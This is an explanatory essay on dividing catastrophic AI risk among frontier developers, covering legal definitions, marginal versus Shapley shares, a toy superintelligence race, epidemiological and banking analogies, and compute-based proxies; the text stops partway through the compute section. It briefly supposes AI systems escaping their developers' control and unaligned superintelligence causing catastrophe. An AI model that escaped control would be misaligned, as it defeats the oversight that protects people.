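# Measuring One AI Developer's Share of Catastrophic Risk

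## What a developer's share of the risk could mean

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At the centre of each system is a model, a program that gets its abilities from training on huge amounts of data, and the same few models now answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for customers across the world. Some of what they can do is dangerous. When California's legislature passed a safety law for such models in 2025, it gave as its reasons the prospect of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. (The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy from an archive of AI laws.)

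Researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or more. Suppose there is some probability that AI from any developer, or from several together, causes a catastrophe in a stated period, and call it the aggregate risk. The question is how much of this risk to attribute to one company.

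Someone who puts the total risk of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% might both assign a quarter of it to the same company. Often they will disagree about the fraction too, because a person who expects 20% usually has a particular course of events in mind, and some companies matter more to it than others. The larger problem is that "catastrophe", "developer" and "belongs to" each have several reasonable readings, and a developer's share depends on how each term is read.

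### What counts as a catastrophe

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy that sets out how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, manages extreme risks. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The definition includes no numbers. In a footnote, the company explains that it uses the words in their plain sense and has not adopted any statute's definition.

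California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Summaries often leave out the serious injuries. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

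These definitions cover very different events. If an unsupervised AI agent released malware that ruined $1.2 billion worth of factory equipment and hurt nobody, the incident would meet California's threshold, but few people would say that it destabilised global systems. Ten thousand separate AI-run thefts of $200,000 each would total $2 billion and still fall outside California's statute, because no single incident is big enough. European rules also cover smaller harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine sets of AI rules, found that all the current US state bills set high casualty or damage thresholds, while the "serious incidents" in the European Union's AI Act include a single death, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

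The definition of a catastrophe determines which risks count toward a developer's share. With a low threshold, most of the total risk probably comes from comparatively frequent events such as large cyberattacks, whereas with Anthropic's threshold it comes from rare and enormous ones. There is no reason to expect a company to account for the same fraction of both.

### Who the frontier developers are

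The capability frontier is the most advanced set of abilities that any existing model has, and a frontier developer is, loosely, a company that trains models at or near it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act also contains a relative definition, which describes "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Unlike a fixed number of operations, this definition adjusts as the field advances, but people can dispute which models match the most advanced ones.

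OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on most lists in late 2026, and Meta, Microsoft and xAI appear on some. According to CSIS, the US government's testing centre has agreements to examine new models from all of these companies except Meta. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at about five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS counted only two, OpenAI and xAI, because it relied on public estimates of training compute, which put just three models above the law's threshold as of May 2026.

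Two is almost certainly too low. An earlier Californian bill paired the same threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company that spends nearly a hundred times the bill's figure in one quarter has very probably passed 10^26 operations, whether or not outsiders can show it.

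A calculation that covers only American companies leaves out part of the aggregate risk. Epoch AI counts six leading Chinese AI firms, which together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI combined. But the best downloadable model on Epoch's index of hacking ability comes from a Chinese developer, Z.ai, and it scores as high as the leading closed models did six or seven months earlier.

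### Absolute risk, marginal contribution and share

"A company's risk" may mean any of three quantities, which a simple example can distinguish. Suppose three people share a house, and each has their own door, which they never lock. There is a 12% chance that a burglar comes down the street this year, and a burglar who comes will try every door. So the chance of a burglary is 12%.

Ana's unlocked door alone would let the burglar in, so the absolute risk from Ana is 12%. If she starts locking it, the burglar will use one of the other unlocked doors, so the risk to the house stays at 12% and her marginal contribution is zero. If the 12% is divided among the three housemates, who are equally careless, her share is a third.

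If the burglar instead picks one door at random and goes home if it's locked, each unlocked door accounts for 4 percentage points of risk. Locking any one of them removes 4 points, and 4 is a third of 12, so all the measures agree. They differ only when the routes to harm overlap, so that one person's carelessness can lead to the harm even if another person is careful. I think most disagreement about shares is about how much the risks from different AI developers overlap in this way.

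Absolute risk is the risk from one developer's systems, without subtracting the risk that others would cause anyway. Marginal contribution is R − R₋ᵢ, where R is the aggregate risk with every developer present and R₋ᵢ is the aggregate risk without developer i. A share is the fraction of the aggregate risk assigned to one developer, where all developers' fractions sum to one.

Only shares are guaranteed to add up to the total risk. With the burglar who tries every door, the absolute risks add up to 36%, three times the true figure of 12%, and the marginal contributions add up to zero. Each housemate can truthfully say that locking their own door would make no difference, and if they all leave their doors unlocked for that reason, the house stays just as easy to rob.

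The last definition uses the word "assigned" because a share depends on a rule for dividing the risk. Absolute risk and marginal contribution are, at least in principle, facts about the world once someone has said what "without it" means. It could mean that the company closes tomorrow, leaving its published research behind, or that it never existed. Three identical housemates get equal shares by symmetry, but for developers of unequal size somebody has to choose a rule. One option is the Shapley value, which averages a developer's marginal contribution over every order in which the developers could be added.

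Anthropic has already changed its commitments because of the difference between absolute and marginal risk. In earlier versions of its policy, it promised to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It still commits to reporting, threat by threat, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to admitting when that risk is significant even if its marginal contribution is limited. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own systems add little, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors. Where that argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. These requirements seem right, because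 when there are many developers, all of them can make the same argument at the same time.

A developer's share of the risk is judged before any harm, on what people can know at that point, whereas blame for a harm that has happened depends on causation, negligence and intent. Suppose the burglar uses Ana's door. Her share of the risk was a third, but an insurer will want to know whose door it was and whether she knew the lock was broken, and may hold her responsible for the whole loss. The other two were just as careless but got lucky. Similarly, a company that carried 5% of the risk could turn out to have built the model behind a disaster, and one that carried 40% could have had nothing to do with it.

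### Who wants the number

Anyone who wants developers to pay in advance for a common loss, through a levy, an insurance pool or shared liability, needs shares that add up to the whole, because the payments have to cover the full loss. A regulator who wants to leave minor developers alone needs to know whether a developer's contribution is small enough to ignore. California's legislators had this concern because they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A company considering holding back, or a government that might require it to, needs to know the company's marginal contribution, because restraint is meant to reduce the total risk.

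Using the wrong quantity can cause harm. A regulator who exempted everyone with a negligible marginal contribution would exempt all three housemates and leave no one answerable for a 12% risk. The opposite error is to assume that if a company with a large share stopped, the risk would drop by that much. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. A company competing to develop AI has an obvious interest in believing this, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

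Officials may soon face the question. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that include authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown of a company's models in an emergency. Alexander notes that AI companies have begun to suggest coordinating to slow progress. The change in risk if they all slow down has to be calculated separately, because it can't be found by adding up the effects of each company slowing down alone.

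### Six candidate measures

No one can directly measure the risk from a developer, so people use a proxy that they can measure or at least estimate. There are six main candidates.

1. Computing power: a developer that uses more of it to train and run models gets a larger share.
2. Users and revenue: the more people and organisations rely on a developer's models, and the more heavily, the more occasions there are for something to go wrong.
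3. Position at the capability frontier: whoever has the most advanced model is the first to bring each new dangerous ability into existence, and so carries more than those who follow.
4. What a model adds: a developer counts only for the harm that its model makes possible beyond what people could already do with the models available.
5. Safety practices: usage filters, monitoring and protection against theft reduce the share of a developer that has them, to the extent that they work.
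6. Release of weights or methods: a developer that publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters that anyone needs to run it), or the techniques for building one like it, takes on some of the risk from what others then do.

Laws and company policies already use most of these measures, but only to decide whom to regulate or when safeguards apply. California uses compute and revenue, and New York and Illinois have settled on matching thresholds, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists benchmark results and the number of registered end-users among its criteria, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. California's SB 53 partly adopts the idea of counting only what a model adds. It excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form from a source other than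 a foundation model, its term for a broad general-purpose model. A developer can therefore argue that the information was available in a library, but not that a rival's chatbot would have provided it. Laws have made less use of release and copying. New York's law at first covered distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

Few people have proposed any of the six as a complete theory of shares, so it would be unfair to criticise a threshold for failing as one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing the earlier bill, describes thresholds as imperfect proxies, which favour whatever is easy to measure and draw sharp lines across risks that mostly vary by degree. It also advises lawmakers to choose a threshold to suit their purpose. A headcount limit may therefore be sensible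 for protecting start-ups even though headcount is almost no guide to danger.

A year after SB 53 passed, which companies it should cover is still debated. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design decisions that California has yet to work through. When the state reviews its definitions, it must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training begins which side of the threshold it will be on. That is a good test for a legal threshold. But the statute gives the same duties to a frontier developer with $501 million in revenue and one with $50 billion, and that isn't evidence that they pose the same risk.

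## Three ways to divide one risk among several developers

Even if we knew every probability exactly, we would still need a rule for dividing the risk among the developers. When there are only a few developers and each is very dangerous, the choice of rule can change one company's share of the total from 3% to 81%.

### A race among three developers

Suppose that three companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything and is powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and those that succeed are equally likely to be first. The first system has a 10% chance of being aligned, which means that it reliably does what its makers intended. If it is aligned, it stops anyone from building a dangerous one later. If it isn't, the result is a catastrophe. These numbers are invented to keep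 the arithmetic short.

With one developer, the risk is 80% × 90%, or 72%. With two, there is a 4% chance that both fail to build anything, so the risk is 96% × 90%, or 86.4%. With three, the chance that all of them fail drops to 0.8%, and the risk is 99.2% × 90%, or 89.28%. For n developers, the risk is R(n) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ). Each additional developer adds a fifth as much risk as the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the others fail.

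Each of the three companies makes a marginal contribution of 89.28 − 86.4 = 2.88 points to the 89.28% risk. This last-in figure is the risk a company adds if it joins after the other two. The first-in figure, 72 points, is the difference in risk between a world where the company is the only developer and a world with no developers. The Shapley value averages a company's contribution over every order in which the three could join. Each company is equally likely to come first, second or last, so its Shapley value is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88, which is 29.76 points.

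| Rule | Points for each company | Fraction of the total risk | Sum over all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-in | 2.88 | about 3% | 8.64 points (10% of the total) |
| First-in | 72 | about 81% | 216 points (242% of the total) |
| Shapley value | 29.76 | one third | 89.28 points (100%) |

As in the housemates example, the last-in figures leave most of the risk unassigned, and the first-in figures count the same catastrophe up to three times.

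Scaling either set of figures to add up to 100% works for identical companies, and each gets a third. It fails when the companies differ, because a last-in figure can be negative. Even the 2.88 points are a net figure. If the companies' chances of alignment are independent too, removing one company from the race averts a catastrophe in about 5.6% of possible futures and causes one in about 2.7%. In that 2.7%, the missing company would have come first with an aligned system, but a rival comes first with an unsafe one instead.

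If one of the three companies is more careful, with a 50% chance of aligning its system, it would create a 40% risk on its own. Adding it to the two careless companies lowers the total from 86.4% to about 76.1%, so its last-in figure is minus 10.3 points. Its Shapley value is plus 8.3 points, or 11% of the total. A company that wants to justify racing will naturally quote the minus 10.3, but this is justified only if its chance of alignment really is 50% and an aligned system that comes first protects everyone from then on. Without that protection, an extra developer in this model can only add risk. The model also holds the rivals' speed and care fixed, although real rivals would respond.

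### The Shapley value and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns by working together. To apply it to AI developers, let R(S) be the aggregate risk if only the companies in group S existed, and let n be the number of companies. The Shapley value of company i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ R(S and i together) − R(S) ]

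The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and s is the number of companies in S. The bracket on the right is what i adds to S. The fraction on the left is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four fairly simple conditions, or axioms, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of its appeal to this uniqueness. Anyone who objects to the shares it produces must therefore object to at least one of the axioms or to the risk figures used as inputs.

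Efficiency is the requirement that the shares add up to the total. It makes the result depend on who counts as a single developer. Suppose two of the three identical racers merge and keep both projects running exactly as before. The total risk is still 89.28%, but the merged company's Shapley value is 51.84 points, or 58% of the risk, down from the 67% the two had between them. The third company's share rises from 33% to 42%, although it changed nothing. California's practice of counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates settles who counts as one company for legal purposes, but it wasn't designed for this calculation. Efficiency also divides the whole risk among the players in the game, so if the only players are developers, then chipmakers, careless customers and the attackers themselves are assigned none of it.

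Under the symmetry axiom, two companies that add the same amount to every possible group get the same share. This is the easiest axiom to reject for AI, because it ignores who started the race. A rule that followed the actual order of entry would also add up to the total. In the example, it would give the pioneer 72 points, the next entrant 14.4 and the latecomer 2.88. For bank risk, Garratt, Webber and Willison's *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* replaces Shapley's equal treatment of orders with a generalised version in which the order matters. The order is hard to choose for AI companies, because the first to be founded, the first to publish the key method and the first to sell a product may be three different companies.

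The dummy axiom gives a zero share to a company that adds no risk to any group. A firm that makes only spam filters would presumably qualify, but a housemate who leaves a door unlocked would not, because the burglar could use that door if the other two were locked. This makes the axiom a safer test for regulatory exemptions than marginal contribution.

Linearity matters most to people who are unsure which model of the risk is right. If they give each model a weight, a company's Shapley value is the weighted average of its values under the separate models. The average has to be taken in percentage points of risk, not in shares of the total, so that models with a higher total risk have more effect on the company's overall share. For example, one model might put the total risk at 2% and assign half of it to a company, while another puts the total at 20% and assigns the company a tenth. Someone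 who finds the models equally plausible should give the company 1.5 percentage points out of 11, or about 14% of the risk. Averaging the two shares, 50% and 10%, would incorrectly give 30%.

### Groups of companies that never existed

Calculating the shares of three companies requires the risk for each of the eight possible groups, including the empty one. With ten companies there are 1,024 groups, and only the group that includes all ten matches the actual world.

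A developer's share can depend on what would have happened without the others. Suppose a leader and a fast follower, which matches the leader's capabilities within months, each have an 80% chance of building superintelligence in the world as it is, so the risk is 86.4%. If the follower would have had the same 80% chance with no leader to learn from, each company's share is half. If the follower instead relies on the leader's published methods and on the leader having shown what is possible, and would have had only a 20% chance alone, its share is 19% and the leader's is 81%. The actual world is the same in both cases, so auditing either company could not reveal which one is true.

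Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010) faced a similar problem in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, where they used the Shapley value to divide the risk of a banking crisis among banks. One of their invented banking systems has five small banks, each with 7% of the system, and five large ones with 13% each. They divide the loss that the system has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. That loss is 14.3 cents per dollar, the amount the system loses when two large banks fail.

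The Shapley value also requires a risk figure for every subgroup of banks, and there are two sensible ways to get one. The first is to work out each subgroup's own one-in-a-thousand loss, which puts 34% of the total risk on the small banks. The second is to count what each subgroup loses in the whole system's one-in-a-thousand event, which puts 0% on the small banks because only large banks fail in that event. When the economists link the banks' failures a little more closely, the system's one-in-a-thousand loss becomes 15.4 cents, the amount lost when four small banks fail. The second method then puts 100% of the risk on the small banks.

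Both calculations are Shapley values, so in each the shares add up exactly to the total. Tarashev and colleagues recommend using each subgroup's own losses to limit how much banks add to the risk of a system-wide event, and using losses in that event to set fair premiums for insurance against it. By the same reasoning, the first calculation would suit an AI levy and the second an AI insurance pool. Somebody still has to decide whether a company pays for making a catastrophe more likely or for its expected part in a catastrophe specified beforehand.

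The banking work also gives a reason to be wary of proxies based on size. In Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, three large banks hold 40% of a hypothetical system. They carry 43% of its risk when five small banks make up the rest, and 68% when 25 smaller ones do, although the large banks themselves are unchanged. The economists then applied the method to 20 real institutions. The largest had the largest share of the risk, but one of the smallest, which had a comparatively high chance of default, had the fourth-largest share.

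### When failures overlap

The rules agree closely when the risks are small and independent. If each company in the race has a 1% chance of building superintelligence instead of 80%, the total risk is 2.67%. The first-in figure for one company is 0.9 points and the last-in figure is 0.88, so all three rules give it between 33.0% and 33.7% of the total. The risks hardly overlap because two companies would almost never both succeed. The choice of rule therefore matters little to people who expect each developer to pose a small, separate risk, but a great deal to people who think any one of several companies could well destroy the world.

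Even when each developer's risk is small, first-in and last-in figures can differ widely if the risks are correlated. AI developers train their systems in similar ways, so a technique that fails at one company may fail at all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method all three companies use has a hidden flaw, and that any system built with it would then escape control and cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 10%. Every last-in figure is zero, because removing one company leaves the risk unchanged, and every first-in figure is 10 points, because any one company alone would create the same risk. If the three companies had independent 10% chances of failure instead, the total would be 27.1% and each last-in figure would be 8.1 points.

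Reality presumably lies between the two. If there is an 8% chance of a flaw shared by all three companies and a 2% chance of a separate failure at each, the total risk is 13.4%. One company alone would create a 9.8% risk, but removing it from the three would lower the total by only 1.8 points. Finding and fixing the shared flaw would remove more than half of the total. A company whose marginal contribution is small could therefore still reduce the risk substantially by discovering the flaw and telling the others.

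Philosophers and lawyers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one cause and each alone would have been enough. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives the example of two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, but people would hold both responsible. The paper's measure of responsibility is also a Shapley value, calculated from which groups of people could have prevented the outcome.

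Epidemiologists use the term attributable fraction for the proportion of cases of a disease that would disappear if people were no longer exposed to some cause, which makes it a last-in figure. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, note that people in lawsuits had interpreted it as the likelihood that the exposure caused a particular person's illness, though the two can differ widely. Gatto and Campbell (2010) explain in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* that Greenland and Robins separated etiologic cases, in which the exposure was a cause of the disease when it occurred, from excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. If one cause makes someone ill and another would have done so a year later, the attributable fraction can miss the first cause.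 Gatto and Campbell warn that with enough redundancy, a real cause may appear not to be a cause at all.

In the three-way race, each company's system causes the catastrophe in 29.76% of possible futures. Removing any one company lowers the risk by only 2.88 percentage points, because in most of those futures a rival would later build an equally unsafe system.

By contrast, correlation makes a banking crisis worse, because the crisis consists of many banks failing together. In the 2009 calculations, ten of twenty equal banks become more exposed to a shared source of trouble, while the other ten stay as they are. The more exposed group's share of the risk rises from 44% to about 60%, and the total expected loss in a crisis rises from 4.0% to 6.8% of the system's size. When a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, as in the race, correlation lowers the total risk because failures tend to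 happen together, which leaves more futures with none. Anyone applying the bank method to AI first has to decide whether a catastrophe takes one failure or many.

### When causes need each other

In the examples so far, each company could cause the catastrophe alone, but some catastrophes might require two companies' products. Attackers could use one company's model to find a flaw in widely used software and another company's agents to exploit it on a huge scale, and the attack would fail if either product were missing. In such cases, the last-in figures add up to more than the total risk, and the first-in figures add up to less.

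Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. By the same reasoning, alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because many of the cancers needed both causes. Smoking alone adds 3 cases to the rate among people who do neither, and alcohol alone adds 2, which leaves 7 of the 12 unexplained. The Shapley value assigns 6 cases to smoking and 5 to alcohol, and the remaining case would have occurred without either.

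Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum of the percentages attributed to each cause "has no upper limit" when enough causes interact. They describe a dispute from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. Some opponents added up the percentages for causes such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that much less than 40% was left over for work. This rebuttal fails because one cancer can have several causes. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI companies. If closing one company would cut the risk by 60% and closing another would cut it by 50%, both figures may be right, and closing a third may still reduce the risk.

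Real data show how much the order of removal can matter. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, analysed seven risk factors for heart disease in a survey of 2,217 Americans aged 40 and over. When they took the factors one at a time, adjusting for the others, the attributable fractions added up to about 203%. When they removed the factors one after another, the fractions added up to 90% in every order, but smoking accounted for 4% of cases when it was removed second to last and 21% when it was removed second. Averaged over all 5,040 orders, smoking accounted for 11%. This average is the Shapley value, because each order of removal is an order of joining in reverse.

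One of the seven factors was being 60 or older, which no health policy can remove. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that such a fraction tells us how much disease we could prevent only if some intervention would remove the excess risk and change nothing else. In her example, persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect mortality very differently from mass liposuction, so the number of deaths prevented by ending obesity depends on how it is ended. To estimate the risk without a given company, we likewise have to specify how the company is removed, even if we mean that it closes tomorrow. A court order would scatter its staff among its competitors, while a sale would give its models to one of them, and the remaining risk would differ.

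Levine also cites a stronger objection from the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who held that when several causes act together, any attempt to divide the outcome among them is meaningless. Rothman and Greenland make a similar point with a breed of chicken that develops yellow legs only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. They say no reasonable method can allocate part of the yellow color to the genes and part to the corn.

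This objection would be hard to answer if a share were supposed to be a fact about causation. But AI developers who had to pay a levy could accept the Shapley value as a fair way to split it even where no division is factually correct, just as people split a restaurant bill without believing that they are discovering who caused it.

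## Measuring share by computing power

Calculating a Shapley value requires a risk figure for every possible group of developers, and nobody has those figures. Computing power, usually called compute, is much easier to measure, because training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on physical chips that somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity. One simple proposal is to use a developer's share of compute as a proxy for its share of the risk.

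### Why compute might track risk

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating by compute. It connects compute to risk in three steps. First, models trained with more compute reach a lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. This pattern is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Second, models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Third, a more capable model is more useful to an attacker, and more people will rely on it where a failure would do serious harm.

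Compute also has practical advantages over more direct measures of danger, such as tests of what a model can do. A developer has to plan a large training run in advance, so a regulator can learn its size before the model exists. A company might lower its model's score on one test without making the model much weaker, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods makes the model worse. The cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. Using more compute also costs more money. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a limit at that level would not affect universities or most start-ups.

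Lawmakers found these advantages persuasive. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision, still gave this figure in July 2026, but the Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the legislators call compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and say that benchmarks should supplement it. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps to identify general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

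California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the department is to aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that people outside the company can verify. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes a similar point about AI law in general. Its main reason for using compute is that it offers an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

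### Counting the operations in a training run

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The training compute C is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

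where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, N counts only the active ones.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, tests the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained this model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the very long texts in part of the training data, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple rule's estimate is only about 6% too low.

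The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed they reach, usually between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average for the 23 models with enough public information to use both. An error of that size hardly matters for a legal threshold when the models on either side differ by factors of ten, but it matters more for shares. If two developers used the same amount of compute and an outsider overestimates one developer's compute by a factor of 1.4, that developer's estimated share is 58% instead of 50%.

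Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves the model by rewarding good results. The European recital adds the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave out such data because developers can reuse it for other models. They would also leave out experiments and abandoned runs.

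### Four meanings of "compute share"

A developer's compute could mean what it uses for its largest training run, for all its training, for all its research and training, or for everything, including inference (running finished models for users). Suppose two companies divide their compute as follows, in arbitrary units.

| What counts | Company A | Company B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | 6 | 14 | 30% |
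| All training | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| All research and training | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| All compute, including inference | 100 | 50 | 67% |

Company A has either less than a third or two thirds of the compute, depending on which compute is counted. The example is invented, but real companies also use most of their compute for things other than their final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments.

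People who worry that a dangerous new ability will first appear during training have reason to look at the largest training run. Research compute matters more to those who expect AI to speed up its own development, and total compute matters more to those who fear huge numbers of AI agents working at once. The legal thresholds apply to single models, so they are closest to the largest-run measure. But outsiders have to guess the size of the run for many closed models, and the best public estimates of each company's computing power are for total compute.

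### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI measures total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the combined peak speed of a developer's AI chips. In September 2026 it published estimates for five American developers as of December 2025. One of them, SpaceXAI, is the former xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The last column below shows each developer's median estimate as a share of the sum of all five medians.

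| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Fraction of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

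The figure for OpenAI is relatively firm. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending, that gives nearly the same number of chips. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, while press reports put its spending on cloud compute at only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year, but the gap still casts some doubt on the memo's figure.

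Google DeepMind has the widest range, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company. If the other four medians are right, DeepMind's fraction could be from 18% to 36%.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. Their share depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. The September medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger figure and 51% of the smaller one.

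Much of the remaining compute runs smaller companies' language models, models that anyone can download, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. OpenAI had 28% of the five leading developers' compute, but about 11% of all the compute that was running. The smaller figure makes sense as a share of the risk only if a chip that ranks Instagram posts is as dangerous as one that trains a frontier model.

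Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Chips that Google designed itself provide the equivalent of nearly 4 million of these, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

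Use and ownership differ because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. Measuring share by ownership would therefore assign almost none to OpenAI and a lot to Oracle, which mainly rents its chips out. This makes ownership a poor way to compare developers, though it might help a regulator find out who can switch the chips off.

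Even use of computing power is hard to define. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and Epoch leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them could add up to 25% to that total, which would raise OpenAI's share of the five developers' computing power from 28% to 33%. Rental agreements can also change the figures within weeks. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Before either company had trained anything new, this contract alone would change the December 2025 figures, raising Anthropic's share from 19% to 24% and cutting SpaceXAI's from 10% to 5%.

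### From compute to risk

Suppose these problems were solved, and everyone agreed that developer A's largest run took 10^27 operations and developer B's took 10^26. We would still need to know how risk rises with compute to turn these numbers into shares of the risk.

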